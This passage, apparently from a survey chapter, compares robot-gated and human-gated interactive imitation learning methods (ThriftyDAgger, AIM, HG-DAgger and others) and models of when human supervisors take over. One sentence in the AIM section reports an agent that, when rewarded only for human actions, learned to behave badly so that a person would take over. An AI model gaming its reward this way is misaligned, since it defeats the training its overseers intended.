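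More fundamentally, a quantile ranks states against each other without measuring how valuable help would be. The robot asks for help in roughly the riskiest 1% of states, whether its policy almost never fails or needs help most of the time. The budget limits interruptions, but the user has to decide how many are worthwhile. Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the budget over time, for instance allowing more requests during training than afterwards, and fewer at night, when fewer operators are available.

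### Weighing switches against time in control

To compare the load on the supervisor, Hoque and colleagues define burden as

B = C × (L + I).

The letters mean different things here than in the earlier inequality. C is the number of interventions per attempt, and I is the number of human actions per intervention. L is the time lost in switching to human control and back, measured in time steps that each last as long as one action. The burden multiplies out to C × L plus the total number of human actions.

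The table gives the results for the ring task. The first two columns of numbers are averages over successful training attempts. The last two show how the finished policies performed, first alone and then with a supervisor available.

| Method | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
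| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted least often but kept the person busy longest, so the comparison depends on L. Its burden is 0.88L + 43.6, and SafeDAgger's is 3.89L + 19.8. The two are equal when

L = (43.6 − 19.8) / (3.89 − 0.88) ≈ 8.

ThriftyDAgger is therefore less work for the person only if switching takes more than about 8 time steps per interruption. The break-even point is about 38 steps against HG-DAgger and 52 against LazyDAgger. In a later study with the same task, people took about 2 seconds per action, which puts the three break-even points at roughly 16, 78 and 107 seconds. Switching may well take less time than that for someone who only has to change windows on a screen, but it may take more for someone who has to walk across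 a building.

Hoque and colleagues averaged only over successful attempts, because failed ones run until the 175-step limit and would distort the counts. These averages leave out the human work that went into failures. Over all 10,000 training steps, ThriftyDAgger led to 84 interventions and 4,153 human actions, compared with 82 interventions and 996 actions for LazyDAgger. By these totals, LazyDAgger required less human work, however much effort each switch between robot and human control takes.

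But LazyDAgger also left many failures uncorrected. With the person's help during training, the robot completed 37 of 67 attempts under LazyDAgger and 76 of 86 under ThriftyDAgger. Dividing the person's total work by the number of completed tasks gives 2.2 interventions and 27 actions per success for LazyDAgger, and 1.1 interventions and 55 actions for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less work per success if an interruption is more work than about 25 actions. Its break-even point against HG-DAgger, under which all 83 attempts succeeded, rises to about 88 actions.

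### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the cost of watching, which makes HG-DAgger look too cheap. In an average successful attempt with HG-DAgger, the policy was in control for 97.1 steps, and the supervisor had to watch all of them. Let w be the cost of watching for one step, as a fraction of the cost of controlling the robot for one step. HG-DAgger's burden then becomes

1.49L + 20.3 + 97.1w.

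If w is above 0.24, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than HG-DAgger, even if switching takes no effort. In that case, at w = 0.5, for example, HG-DAgger's burden is about 69 and ThriftyDAgger's is 43.6. Watching a single robot arm closely enough to catch a jam probably takes more than a quarter of the effort of steering it. The figures for ThriftyDAgger assume that the supervisor looks away between requests.

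The formula also leaves out any harm to the task from time lost in switching. *LazyDAgger* explicitly assumes that the task can pause while control switches between the robot and the person. In the ring experiment, the simulation stopped during takeovers until the person pressed a key, so a slow response could not harm the task. A robot carrying a full cup or driving in traffic can't always stop like this.

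The burden measure counts every interruption the same, whether the person is resting or in the middle of a difficult calculation. It excludes the unaided attempts that ThriftyDAgger uses to learn about risk. It also excludes the consequences of failures when the robot doesn't ask for help, so a gate that never requests help has a burden of zero.

### How well the policies learned

ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where a person who knew the task decided when to intervene. The experiment doesn't establish that a few automatic thresholds are better than a person at timing interventions, because ThriftyDAgger's long takeovers also produced far more training data. Including the initial demonstrations, its policy learned from 6,840 human actions, against 4,392 for HG-DAgger and 3,683 for LazyDAgger. The action counts correspond to a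 single training run per method, so it is unclear how much the success rates would change if someone repeated the training.

The timing of human help seems to matter. Hoque and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger, one without novelty and one without risk, and each succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts. The version without novelty learned from 5,242 human actions, more than HG-DAgger did, but still performed worse.

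With a supervisor available after training, the version without novelty completed 12 of 20 attempts, the version without risk completed 18, and the full method completed all 20. Without the novelty signal, the robot asked for help about once in every three successful attempts, compared with 1.35 times per attempt for the full method. Apparently the risk estimate was too optimistic in unfamiliar states, as one would expect if the network had not been trained on similar states. The risk signal improved the completion rate less in this test, though it made a clear difference to what the policy learned.

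In a second simulated task, the arm stacks one block on another. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, which relies on human judgment, 40 for LazyDAgger and 3 for SafeDAgger. Removing the risk signal lowered ThriftyDAgger's success to 31, and removing the novelty signal lowered it to 8, a pattern similar to that in the ring task. Both blocks started in random positions, which probably made unfamiliar states more common than in the ring task, where the cylinder never moved.

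Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on a physical surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure eight around four pegs, guided only by small camera images. Starting from 25 demonstrations, the policies trained for another 1,500 steps. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A policy cloned from the same 25 demonstrations never succeeded, but it received no extra data to match the corrections the other two received.

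ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of help here. ThriftyDAgger had 27 interventions and 347 human actions, while HG-DAgger had 31 interventions and 301 human actions. Both final policies completed all 15 attempts when help was available. Equal performance still favors ThriftyDAgger when the supervisor has other work to do, because nobody had to watch the robot for trouble.

### Three robots and a card game

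In a user study, Hoque and colleagues had 10 participants, some with no robotics experience, each supervise three simulated arms doing the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled a request for help. They then switched screens, helped every robot in the queue and went back to the game. With HG-DAgger there was no game, and participants watched all three robots and chose when to take over. Everyone used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

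| Method | Completed robot tasks | Card pairs found | Interventions | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234.1 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 219.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | no game | 10.6 | 198.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179.4 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the three robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs of cards than with LazyDAgger. This time ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so its burden was the lowest however heavily each switch is weighted. The gap of about four completed tasks is roughly twice the spread between participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 10 people.

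With HG-DAgger, participants gave the robots their full attention and still completed fewer tasks than when they played cards between requests. Many found it hard to keep track of three robots at once. A person watching three arms may miss a jam that they would have seen coming if they were watching only one. HG-DAgger occupied participants for 793 seconds on average, including 533 seconds controlling a robot. ThriftyDAgger's sessions took 626 seconds and left 260 of them free for the game. Part of the difference in total time was because the computer took longer to draw all three robots at once.

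At the end, participants rated each method from 1 to 5 for mental demand and frustration, two of the scales in NASA-TLX. They gave ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger lower ratings than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. The ratings for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger were similar, although more work got done with ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated people because it interrupted so often that they made little progress in the game, and because the robots seemed to ask for help repeatedly in very similar situations.

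Even so, the three robots needed a person's control for about half of the time steps. At that rate, about six robots would occupy one person full-time, and requests would start to queue well before that. *Fleet-DAgger* (2023) extends the problem to larger fleets that share several supervisors.

### Requests that nobody needed

Later tests have been less favorable. Li and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with their own method, Reward-DAgger, whose gate relies on estimates of task progress. They tested both on four tasks with a real robot arm, such as stacking blocks and taking bread out of a toaster. The policy was a large pretrained model that takes images and instructions as input. After two rounds of corrections, its average success rate had risen from 49% to 53% with ThriftyDAgger and to 64% with Reward-DAgger. However, each task's success rate comes from only 20 attempts, and ThriftyDAgger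 did slightly better on one of the four tasks.

Li and colleagues observed that ThriftyDAgger often requested help during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds. In their experiments, the person who took over kept control until the run ended, so a needless request used up a whole run. The experiments tested when ThriftyDAgger asks for help but not its rule for handing control back to the robot, which might have shortened some of those interruptions.

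A robot can make needless requests even when its estimates are accurate. An unfamiliar state can be harmless, such as when the arm approaches a block from an unusual side, but a threshold based on novelty will still trigger a request. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) adds that uncertainty estimates for dangerous states can fluctuate during training and may not match when people would choose to step in.

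## Learning the supervisor's rule for stepping in: AIM

One way to avoid needless requests is to train the gate on the supervisor's own behavior. Cai, Peng and Zhou took this approach in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (AIM). They motivate it with two examples from MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which a car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic. In the first, a poorly trained policy is driving when the car in front suddenly turns right. The supervisor sees that a takeover is needed, but the disagreement among the policy's networks stays below EnsembleDAgger's threshold, so the agent doesn't ask for help. In the second, a well-trained policy approaches a curve. The supervisor expects it to get through without a collision, but the disagreement exceeds the threshold, so the agent asks for help.

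Two moments can't show how common such errors are. The criticism of fixed thresholds also applies less to ThriftyDAgger, which keeps recalculating its own.

### Training the gate

AIM replaces the ensemble with one extra network, called a proxy Q-function. For a state s and an action a, it outputs a number Q(s, a) that should be high if the supervisor would step in and low otherwise. It is a "proxy" because the agent never receives any reward. The method works as follows:

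1. For one or two warm-up runs, the supervisor watches and takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. The program stores the supervisor's actions in one dataset and the agent's in another.
2. For each state in the supervisor's dataset, training pushes Q toward −1 for the supervisor's action. It pushes Q toward +1 for the action that the current policy would take there, if the two actions differ by more than a tolerance ε.
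3. A second training target spreads these values to earlier states, including some where the supervisor never acted.
4. After the warm-up, the agent asks for help whenever Q for its proposed action exceeds a threshold β. The program sets β so that 5% of the values in the agent's own dataset lie above it.
5. The supervisor keeps control until their action and the policy's differ by no more than ε.
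6. The policy trains on the supervisor's actions, as in HG-DAgger, while the program keeps updating Q and β.

The difference between two actions is their squared distance. The program sets ε once, after the warm-up, to the average difference over the supervisor's dataset. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, any mismatch counts.

Let a₁ be the supervisor's action and a₂ the policy's, and let f be 1 if they differ by more than ε and 0 otherwise. Step 2 then minimizes the average of

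(Q(s, a₁) + 1)² + f × (Q(s, a₂) − 1)².

Suppose the supervisor brakes before a roadblock where the policy would drive on. Training lowers Q for braking and raises it for driving on. Once the policy has learned to brake there, f becomes 0 and this formula no longer pushes Q up. Disagreement within an ensemble isn't tied to the supervisor's action in this way.

Step 3 uses temporal-difference learning, which ThriftyDAgger also uses to spread its risk estimates to earlier states. AIM moves Q(s, a) toward 0.99 times the highest Q-value of any action in the following state. If that value is 1 at the roadblock, the target is 0.99 one step earlier and about 0.82 twenty steps earlier, which is two seconds in MetaDrive. The agent can therefore ask for help before it goes wrong. AIM's gate is more cautious than ThriftyDAgger's because its formula uses the next action most likely to bring the supervisor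 in, even if the policy would not choose it, while ThriftyDAgger's uses the action the policy chooses.

The two labels come from an earlier human-gated method. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave a value of +1 to a person's action and −1 to the action the person had overridden, and trained the agent to choose actions with high values. They labeled values instead of rewards because learning from a reward requires the state that follows the action, and an overridden action is never carried out. When they rewarded only the human actions, the agent learned nothing useful, since it could earn rewards by behaving badly enough for the person to take over.

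AIM reverses the signs and uses the values only to decide when to request help. Peng and colleagues label actions that a person overrode, whereas AIM labels whatever the current policy would do, using the tolerance ε in place of the person's judgment. This keeps the labels up to date as the policy changes, but it discards most of the information about when the supervisor chose to act. If a supervisor watches the car drift harmlessly within its lane and leaves it alone, no label records that decision. AIM therefore learns where the policy would act differently from the supervisor, which is not quite the same as when the supervisor would step in.

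### Whether requests can fall toward zero

According to Cai and colleagues, AIM asks for help less often as the policy improves. The Q-values should fall as fewer actions get the +1 label, but β is a quantile of those values, so it falls with them. If β is 0.7 and training lowers every value by 0.6, β drops to 0.1 and the same 5% of states remain above it. Only the ranking of the states matters, as with ThriftyDAgger's budget. *Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM)* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the notes to their published code, calls the 5% setting an "intended switch-to-human frequency" and suggests choosing it to fit the budget for expert involvement, although their paper criticizes earlier methods for making users specify a desired rate.

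The request rate can still fall because the program calculates β over all states the agent has visited since the start of training. If the policy no longer drives to the edge of the road but would still handle it badly, old states from there fill the top of the ranking, and fewer than 5% of new states exceed the threshold. The effect disappears once the policy also learns to handle those states, because their values drop and other states take their place at the top.

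This may be what happened on a simplified road with traffic cones, one roadblock and no other cars. After 2,000 training steps, the agent asked for help only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000, it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000, it drove to the goal without asking. If the states on that drive had been typical of the agent's dataset, about one in 20 would still have triggered a request. ThriftyDAgger was still asking for help at both obstacles after 4,000 steps.

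The main experiments don't show the same decline. The supervisor controlled 24% of training steps in MetaDrive and 9% in MiniGrid, a grid world in which an agent opens doors to reach a goal. These shares are higher than 5% because each request starts a takeover that can last several steps. If the agent requested help on a constant 5% of the steps it controlled, takeovers would have to average about six steps in MetaDrive and two in MiniGrid. Both lengths are plausible, so the totals fit a constant request rate, but they also fit rarer requests with longer takeovers.

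A comparison with ThriftyDAgger suggests that the supervisor's share of actions under AIM did not fall to almost nothing in MetaDrive. During the first 4,000 steps, the supervisor stepped in less often under AIM than under ThriftyDAgger. But AIM had used 1,900 supervisor actions by step 7,700, while ThriftyDAgger took 9,500 steps to use 2,000. After step 4,000, AIM must therefore have used supervisor actions at a higher rate than ThriftyDAgger, unless ThriftyDAgger had used about 1,700 of its 2,000 by then.

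A fixed threshold would let requests stop altogether. If β were 0, halfway between the two labels, the agent would stop asking for help once all its values were negative. But with a badly calibrated network, the agent might ask constantly or never, which a quantile prevents. Reward-DAgger, the progress-based method, uses fixed thresholds. Li and colleagues chose its settings in simulation and kept them the same across tasks and rounds of training, so a policy that stops failing also stops asking, apart from false alarms. AIM mainly adapts which states the agent asks in, and the user largely determines the total number of requests by setting the quantile.

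### Results with 2,000 expert-involved steps

In all of AIM's experiments, the supervisor was a trained network, called the expert. The MetaDrive expert had trained for 20 million steps. Cai and colleagues trained each method five times, picked the best version of the policy from each run and tested it without the expert in 50 attempts. The MetaDrive tests used 50 road maps that did not appear in training. The table gives the average share of successful attempts, the number of expert actions and the total number of training steps, with both counts rounded to the nearest hundred.

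| Method | Expert actions, MetaDrive | Success, MetaDrive | Expert actions, MiniGrid | Success, MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0.33 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 of 2,000 | 0.61 | 200 of 2,000 | 0.20 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 400 of 2,000 | 0.62 | 200 of 2,000 | 0.34 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 of 3,600 | 0.60 | 2,000 of 5,600 | 0.38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 of 9,500 | 0.58 | 2,000 of 7,400 | 0.42 |
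| AIM | 1,900 of 7,700 | 0.82 | 400 of 4,400 | 0.63 |

The MetaDrive expert itself succeeded in 0.84 of attempts, so AIM's policy nearly matched it. The MiniGrid expert succeeded in 0.78.

Every method was limited to 2,000 "expert-involved steps". Under human gating, every training step counts toward the limit because the expert has to watch even when the agent is in control, whereas under robot gating only the expert's own actions count. HG-DAgger therefore reached the limit after 2,000 steps of driving, of which the expert controlled 900. AIM's policy learned from more than twice as many expert actions, and the agent had nearly four times as much driving in which its weak points could appear.

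Unlike the earlier burden formula, this count includes watching, but it treats a step of watching as just as much effort as a step of control. If watching took half as much effort, HG-DAgger's run would have used 900 + 0.5 × 1,100 = 1,450 units of effort, and at the same mix of watching and control it could have continued to about step 2,750. Its score would probably have been higher, though it is hard to tell by how much.

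The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is more informative because effort is counted the same way for both methods, and they used almost the same number of expert actions in MetaDrive. AIM's lead of 0.24 there is large compared with the spread between training runs (0.06 for AIM and 0.03 for ThriftyDAgger). In MiniGrid, AIM did better with a fifth as many expert actions. Cai and colleagues used the same threshold for handing back control in all the robot-gated methods, which isolates the rule for asking for help but probably means that ThriftyDAgger ran without its own stricter rule for ending a takeover.

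According to the paper's abstract, AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In the final MetaDrive totals, however, AIM used only about 5% fewer expert actions than ThriftyDAgger. Its success rate was 41% higher in relative terms, which is the closest match to the abstract's 40%.

The count also leaves out the time it takes a person to switch in. A MetaDrive step lasts a tenth of a second, so a six-step takeover would last 0.6 seconds, and there would have been about 300 of them. If a person needed one extra second per takeover to look at the road and find the controls, the switches would add about 3,000 steps to the 1,900 that the paper counts.

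### Early warning and useful data

Cai and colleagues also tested AIM in MetaDrive without temporal-difference learning, so that the gate learned only from the labels. The success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. This version of AIM closely resembles SafeDAgger's classifier. AIM's advantage over older gates therefore seems to depend on using temporal-difference learning to spread the labels to states where the expert never acted.

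Another version labeled rewards instead of values and scored 0.61. The paper describes these rewards as +1 for the expert's action and −1 for the agent's, the opposite of AIM's labels. If the experiment used those signs with the same rule for asking, the agent would have asked for help where it needed it least, and the lower score would be weak evidence that labeling rewards works worse than labeling values.

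A test of the data alone gives better evidence that AIM requests help at useful moments. Cai and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the expert actions that AIM had requested, excluding those from the warm-up. These policies succeeded about as often as policies trained on the same number of actions from Proxy Value Propagation, for which the expert had watched every step. Using equal amounts of data removes the advantage AIM has in the main table, where it collected more data than the human-gated methods.

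They also measured how often the policy's action differed from the expert's in states where the expert braked hard or turned sharply. This rate fell faster with AIM than with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, and after 5,000 steps it was close to the rate with Proxy Value Propagation. But a driver can respond safely to a hazard in more than one way, so the measure may count some harmless differences as errors.

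### No person took part

The main limitation is that no person supervised the agent in any of these experiments. Even the warm-up used the expert network, which took over whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than the tolerance. AIM's labels follow the same rule, so this supervisor matched the gate's assumptions exactly. People may not match them. In a pilot study reported in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), they tended to take over after progress stalled, not after a single poor action.

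People are also less consistent. A driver may pass a cone on the left in one run and on the right in the next. If the policy has learned to pass on the right, AIM will label its action as an error in the first run. A driver who has taken over must then keep control until the policy's action agrees with their own. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations may be faulty and that their method assumes an expert who always acts correctly.

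Tests with people are feasible in MetaDrive. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) had already used it to test another automatically adjusted threshold, first with trained policies as experts and then with a person driving. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) used a human expert to compare a newer, human-gated method with older ones. After 10,000 training steps, the new method's policy succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 45% for ThriftyDAgger and 46% for Proxy Value Propagation.

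Both older methods had scored higher in the AIM experiments, with fewer expert actions. The setups also differed in other ways, such as how long takeovers lasted, so the drop in their scores may not be due to the human expert alone. The comparison left out AIM, so it is unknown whether AIM's lead over ThriftyDAgger would hold with a human expert. The same paper lists AIM among the methods that require continuous monitoring, although AIM's design requires it only during the warm-up.

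## When people take over in practice, and what delay does

In the AIM experiments, the simulated supervisor took over whenever its own action differed enough from the agent's. Many simulated supervisors follow a rule like this, which depends only on the present moment. To test whether people do the same, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm.

### Eight people and a simulated arm

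All eight participants had some experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised three tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. They watched two camera views and steered with a space mouse while the arm learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward). The 24 training runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and a person controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the steps.

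The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and estimated values from it to judge what the robot and the people did. V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state and then following the reference policy. The only reward comes at success and is discounted by 1% per step, so a state n steps from success has a value of about 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.61 at 50.

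V was usually flat or falling over the steps before a takeover, and progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. The robot's actions at takeovers had nearly the same value, relative to the reference policy's actions, as its actions elsewhere, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions.

Reaction time could explain part of this pattern. A person who spots a bad action needs a moment to take over, and by then the action has lowered V. The best-fitting model has a nine-step lookback, which is less than half a second at 20 steps per second, a common rate for these tasks. The study also describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If they were told to do this, the finding partly reflects that instruction.

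To measure the quality of the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps to success after the person's action by the number after the best action. If the best action leads to success in 20 steps and the person's action in 30, the score is 1.5. The average was 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for full demonstrations. These averages look too high to take literally, because the score assumes that the reference policy resumes control after one action, and one poor movement seldom triples the remaining time unless it drops the object or success is only a few steps away. Errors in the estimated values may also have inflated the scores.

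Other measurements also suggest that takeovers were far from expert. In 83% of them, the arm approached success more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from success than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. These results are consistent with how hard it is to take over an arm that is already moving.

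In the states where people had stepped in, the final policies also preferred different actions from the corrections, with equal or higher estimated values. Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect that the person and the policy had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor can't see which solution the policy is heading toward, and a policy that copies every correction may keep switching between the two. Their learning algorithm, Q-OIL, therefore uses corrections as hints about what to try.

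### Predicting a takeover

The rule that these findings contradict comes from Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, who needed simulated supervisors for their experiments. Let a₁ be the supervisor's action, a₂ the policy's action, and m a margin. The simulated supervisor steps in with a high probability, typically 0.95, if

Q(s, a₁) > Q(s, a₂) + m,

and with a probability of 0.05 otherwise. This is called the action-suboptimality rule. Q need not come from the policy that makes the corrections, so the rule can represent people who recognize a bad move but couldn't do better themselves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully represent human behavior.

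Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced it with a progress-aware model. Let k be the number of steps that the supervisor looks back and d a threshold. The chance of a takeover is

- α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < d,
- β otherwise.

The researchers fitted one set of values to all tasks and participants: k = 9, d = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Suppose the arm is 50 steps from success, where V is 0.605. Nine good steps raise V by 0.057 to 0.662, so the chance of a takeover is 0.377. If the arm hovers in place for nine steps instead, V doesn't change and the chance is still 0.377. If it drops the can and ends up 90 steps from success, V falls to 0.405. That change of −0.200 is below the threshold d, so the chance rises to 0.599.

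With these values, the model's probability of stepping in rises when the robot loses ground, but is the same for a stall as for normal progress. This doesn't quite match the description of people stepping in when progress stalls. The two probabilities are also surprisingly high. If the program drew a new random number at every step, this supervisor would leave even a smoothly working robot alone for less than three steps on average. Presumably the program draws less often.

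The progress-aware model still predicted human takeovers better than the alternatives. Out of every 1,000 steps in the test data, a supervisor stepped in at roughly 84. The progress-aware model flagged about 290 steps and caught 51 of the 84, so about five in six of its predicted takeovers did not happen. The action-suboptimality rule flagged about 330 and caught 38, while random guessing at the human rate would catch 7. The comparison may slightly favor the progress-aware model, because Teegavarapu and colleagues say they tuned it on held-out data, the same term they use for the test data.

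Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) start *MILE* from the observation that a supervisor has to decide whether to step in before seeing what the robot will do next. The decision therefore depends on what the person expects the robot to do and on how much is at stake. USC RASC, a robotics center at the University of Southern California, gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly toward a glass. Most people would step in if the glass were full of water, but fewer would if it were empty.

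Let D be the difference in value between the action the person would take and the action they expect from the robot, and let c be the effort of stepping in. Then

chance of a takeover = Φ(D − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 0.5. Statisticians call this a probit model. If D is 3 for the full glass and 1 for the empty one, and c is 2, the chances are 0.84 and 0.16. With awkward controls that raise c to 4, the chance for the full glass also drops to 0.16. The complete model averages over the different actions that the person might have in mind.

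### Learning from moments when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards the steps in which the supervisor leaves the robot alone, but MILE learns from them too. It trains two networks together, the robot's policy and a "mental model" that predicts what the person expects the robot to do. During training, MILE also uses the policy to represent the person's preferences. When the person doesn't step in, training lowers the predicted chance of a takeover, partly by making the policy more likely to choose the actions the person presumably expected. When the person does step in, training raises that chance and also teaches the policy the person's action.

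In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık trained policies on 15 supervised attempts per task. MILE had the best success rate or tied for it on all four tasks, but the simulated supervisor followed MILE's own formula, which favors MILE. A test with a real arm and a human supervisor is more informative. The arm had to put an octagonal block through a tight-fitting hole. With MILE, it reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

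They also asked 10 people to supervise the same task. MILE predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. Always predicting no takeover is easy to beat, since people intervened 30% to 40% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that their formula considers only the present state, although people may wait to see whether a failure is recoverable, and the eight-person study suggests that this is a real limitation.

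A supervisor may also fail to step in because they missed a mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a real robot arm through 64 attempts to put colored shapes into matching holes. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without correction, and the other half supervised an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. Of the attempts that would have succeeded, they unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's and 2.0% of the incompetent robot's.

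These rates imply that about 1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 26% of the incompetent robot's. The incompetent robot fails so often that missing even a modest share of its failures leaves many among the uncorrected attempts. The paper itself gives 7.1% and 4.1%, which are hard to reconcile with its other figures. If this calculation is right, treating a lack of correction as approval is most misleading early in training, when the policy is still poor.

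### Ranking six algorithms

Researchers mostly use simulated supervisors to compare learning methods, so Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulating supervision with their progress-aware model gives the same ranking of methods as human supervision. Four people supervised the training of six methods on two of the three tasks, in 48 runs. The methods were HG-DAgger, RLIF, the reinforcement learning method from the eight-person study (HIL), a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning, and two versions of Q-OIL. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the training with three simulated supervisors. One used the progress-aware model, one used the action-suboptimality rule, and one took over at random at the human rate. All three corrected with a policy of moderate skill, to match the quality of human corrections.

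Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For n methods it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The progress-aware model reached ρ = 1, higher than the other two. A random order of six methods has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking exactly, so the match is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

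But the human ranking is uncertain, since it rests on eight runs per method, four for each task. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available, so their order at the bottom may be accidental, and the two versions of Q-OIL differ in only one component. If a repeat of the human experiment swapped one neighboring pair, ρ would drop to 0.94, and two separate swaps would lower it to 0.89. The model was also built from data on three tasks that included these two, so the test doesn't show that it works for other tasks. ρ also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between methods, which often matters more than their order to someone choosing between them.

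The experiment gives better evidence that the choice of simulated supervisor can change the result of a comparison. HG-DAgger ranked higher with the action-suboptimality rule, and HIL did better with random takeovers. The *RLIF* experiments show a similar effect. RLIF treats each takeover as a penalty to avoid, so it depends on the supervisor's timing. On a simulated walking task, where a good reference policy scores 100, RLIF averaged 104 and HG-DAgger 37 when takeovers depended on the robot's actions. When takeovers came at random, both scored 67. On a task where a robot hand rotates a pen, random timing cut RLIF's success rate from 78% to 35% and HG-DAgger's from 54% to 38%.

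The supervisor's skill also matters. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that never failed, HG-DAgger was competitive with the best methods, but it fell behind as the corrections got worse. A skilled program that corrects every deviation can therefore make imitation look better than it would with people. AIM's experiments and LazyDAgger's walking and running tasks relied on such programs, so their rankings may not hold for human supervisors. ThriftyDAgger's test doesn't have this weakness because it was done with 10 people.

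### Why supervisors wait

None of these models includes a measure of how late a takeover comes, yet people often wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel maps. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, which they could do once per map by placing a waypoint. The researchers simulated how much ground the robot would cover after that.

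Novices usually stepped in when the robot had visibly stopped or met an obstacle. More experienced people waited longer, to give the robot a chance to free itself. One participant with moderate experience reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

The robot covered more ground with help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Patience may not fully explain this, because experienced participants also placed better waypoints. Only five people counted as experienced, and the analysis treats each person's four takeovers as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. On one map, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. Its only serious mistake there came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had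 already explored, and few participants noticed.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) suggest that supervisors step in later as a policy improves because they come to trust it to recover from small errors. In the driving experiments, supervisors sometimes waited to see whether the car would correct itself, and sometimes reacted too late to prevent a crash. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure trust, and they built the growing delay into the experiments by asking supervisors to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved.

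Other studies give some support to a link between higher trust and delay. *When To Seek Help* (2024) fitted a model of trust to data from people who supervised a robot collecting objects. In difficult situations, the estimated chance that they would leave the robot alone was 94% when trust was high and 43% when it was low. In easy situations, they nearly always left it alone. *Do you trust me?*, a study of automated evasive maneuvers, cites earlier driving research that links higher trust to slower takeovers and to not reacting at all. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust reacted faster than those with high trust in the first stage, when they watched variety shows, but there was no significant difference in the second stage, when they watched news.

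The study with colored shapes found the opposite. When the arm's movements were direct or made its target obvious, people corrected the competent robot about a second earlier than the incompetent one, for example after 13.6 seconds instead of 14.8. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, people may have expected more of the competent robot and given the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The competent robot still headed for failure in a quarter of its attempts, so people had little reason to stop paying attention. Trust may delay corrections mainly when failures are so rare that people's attention drifts, which this experiment could not show.

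### What a late rescue teaches

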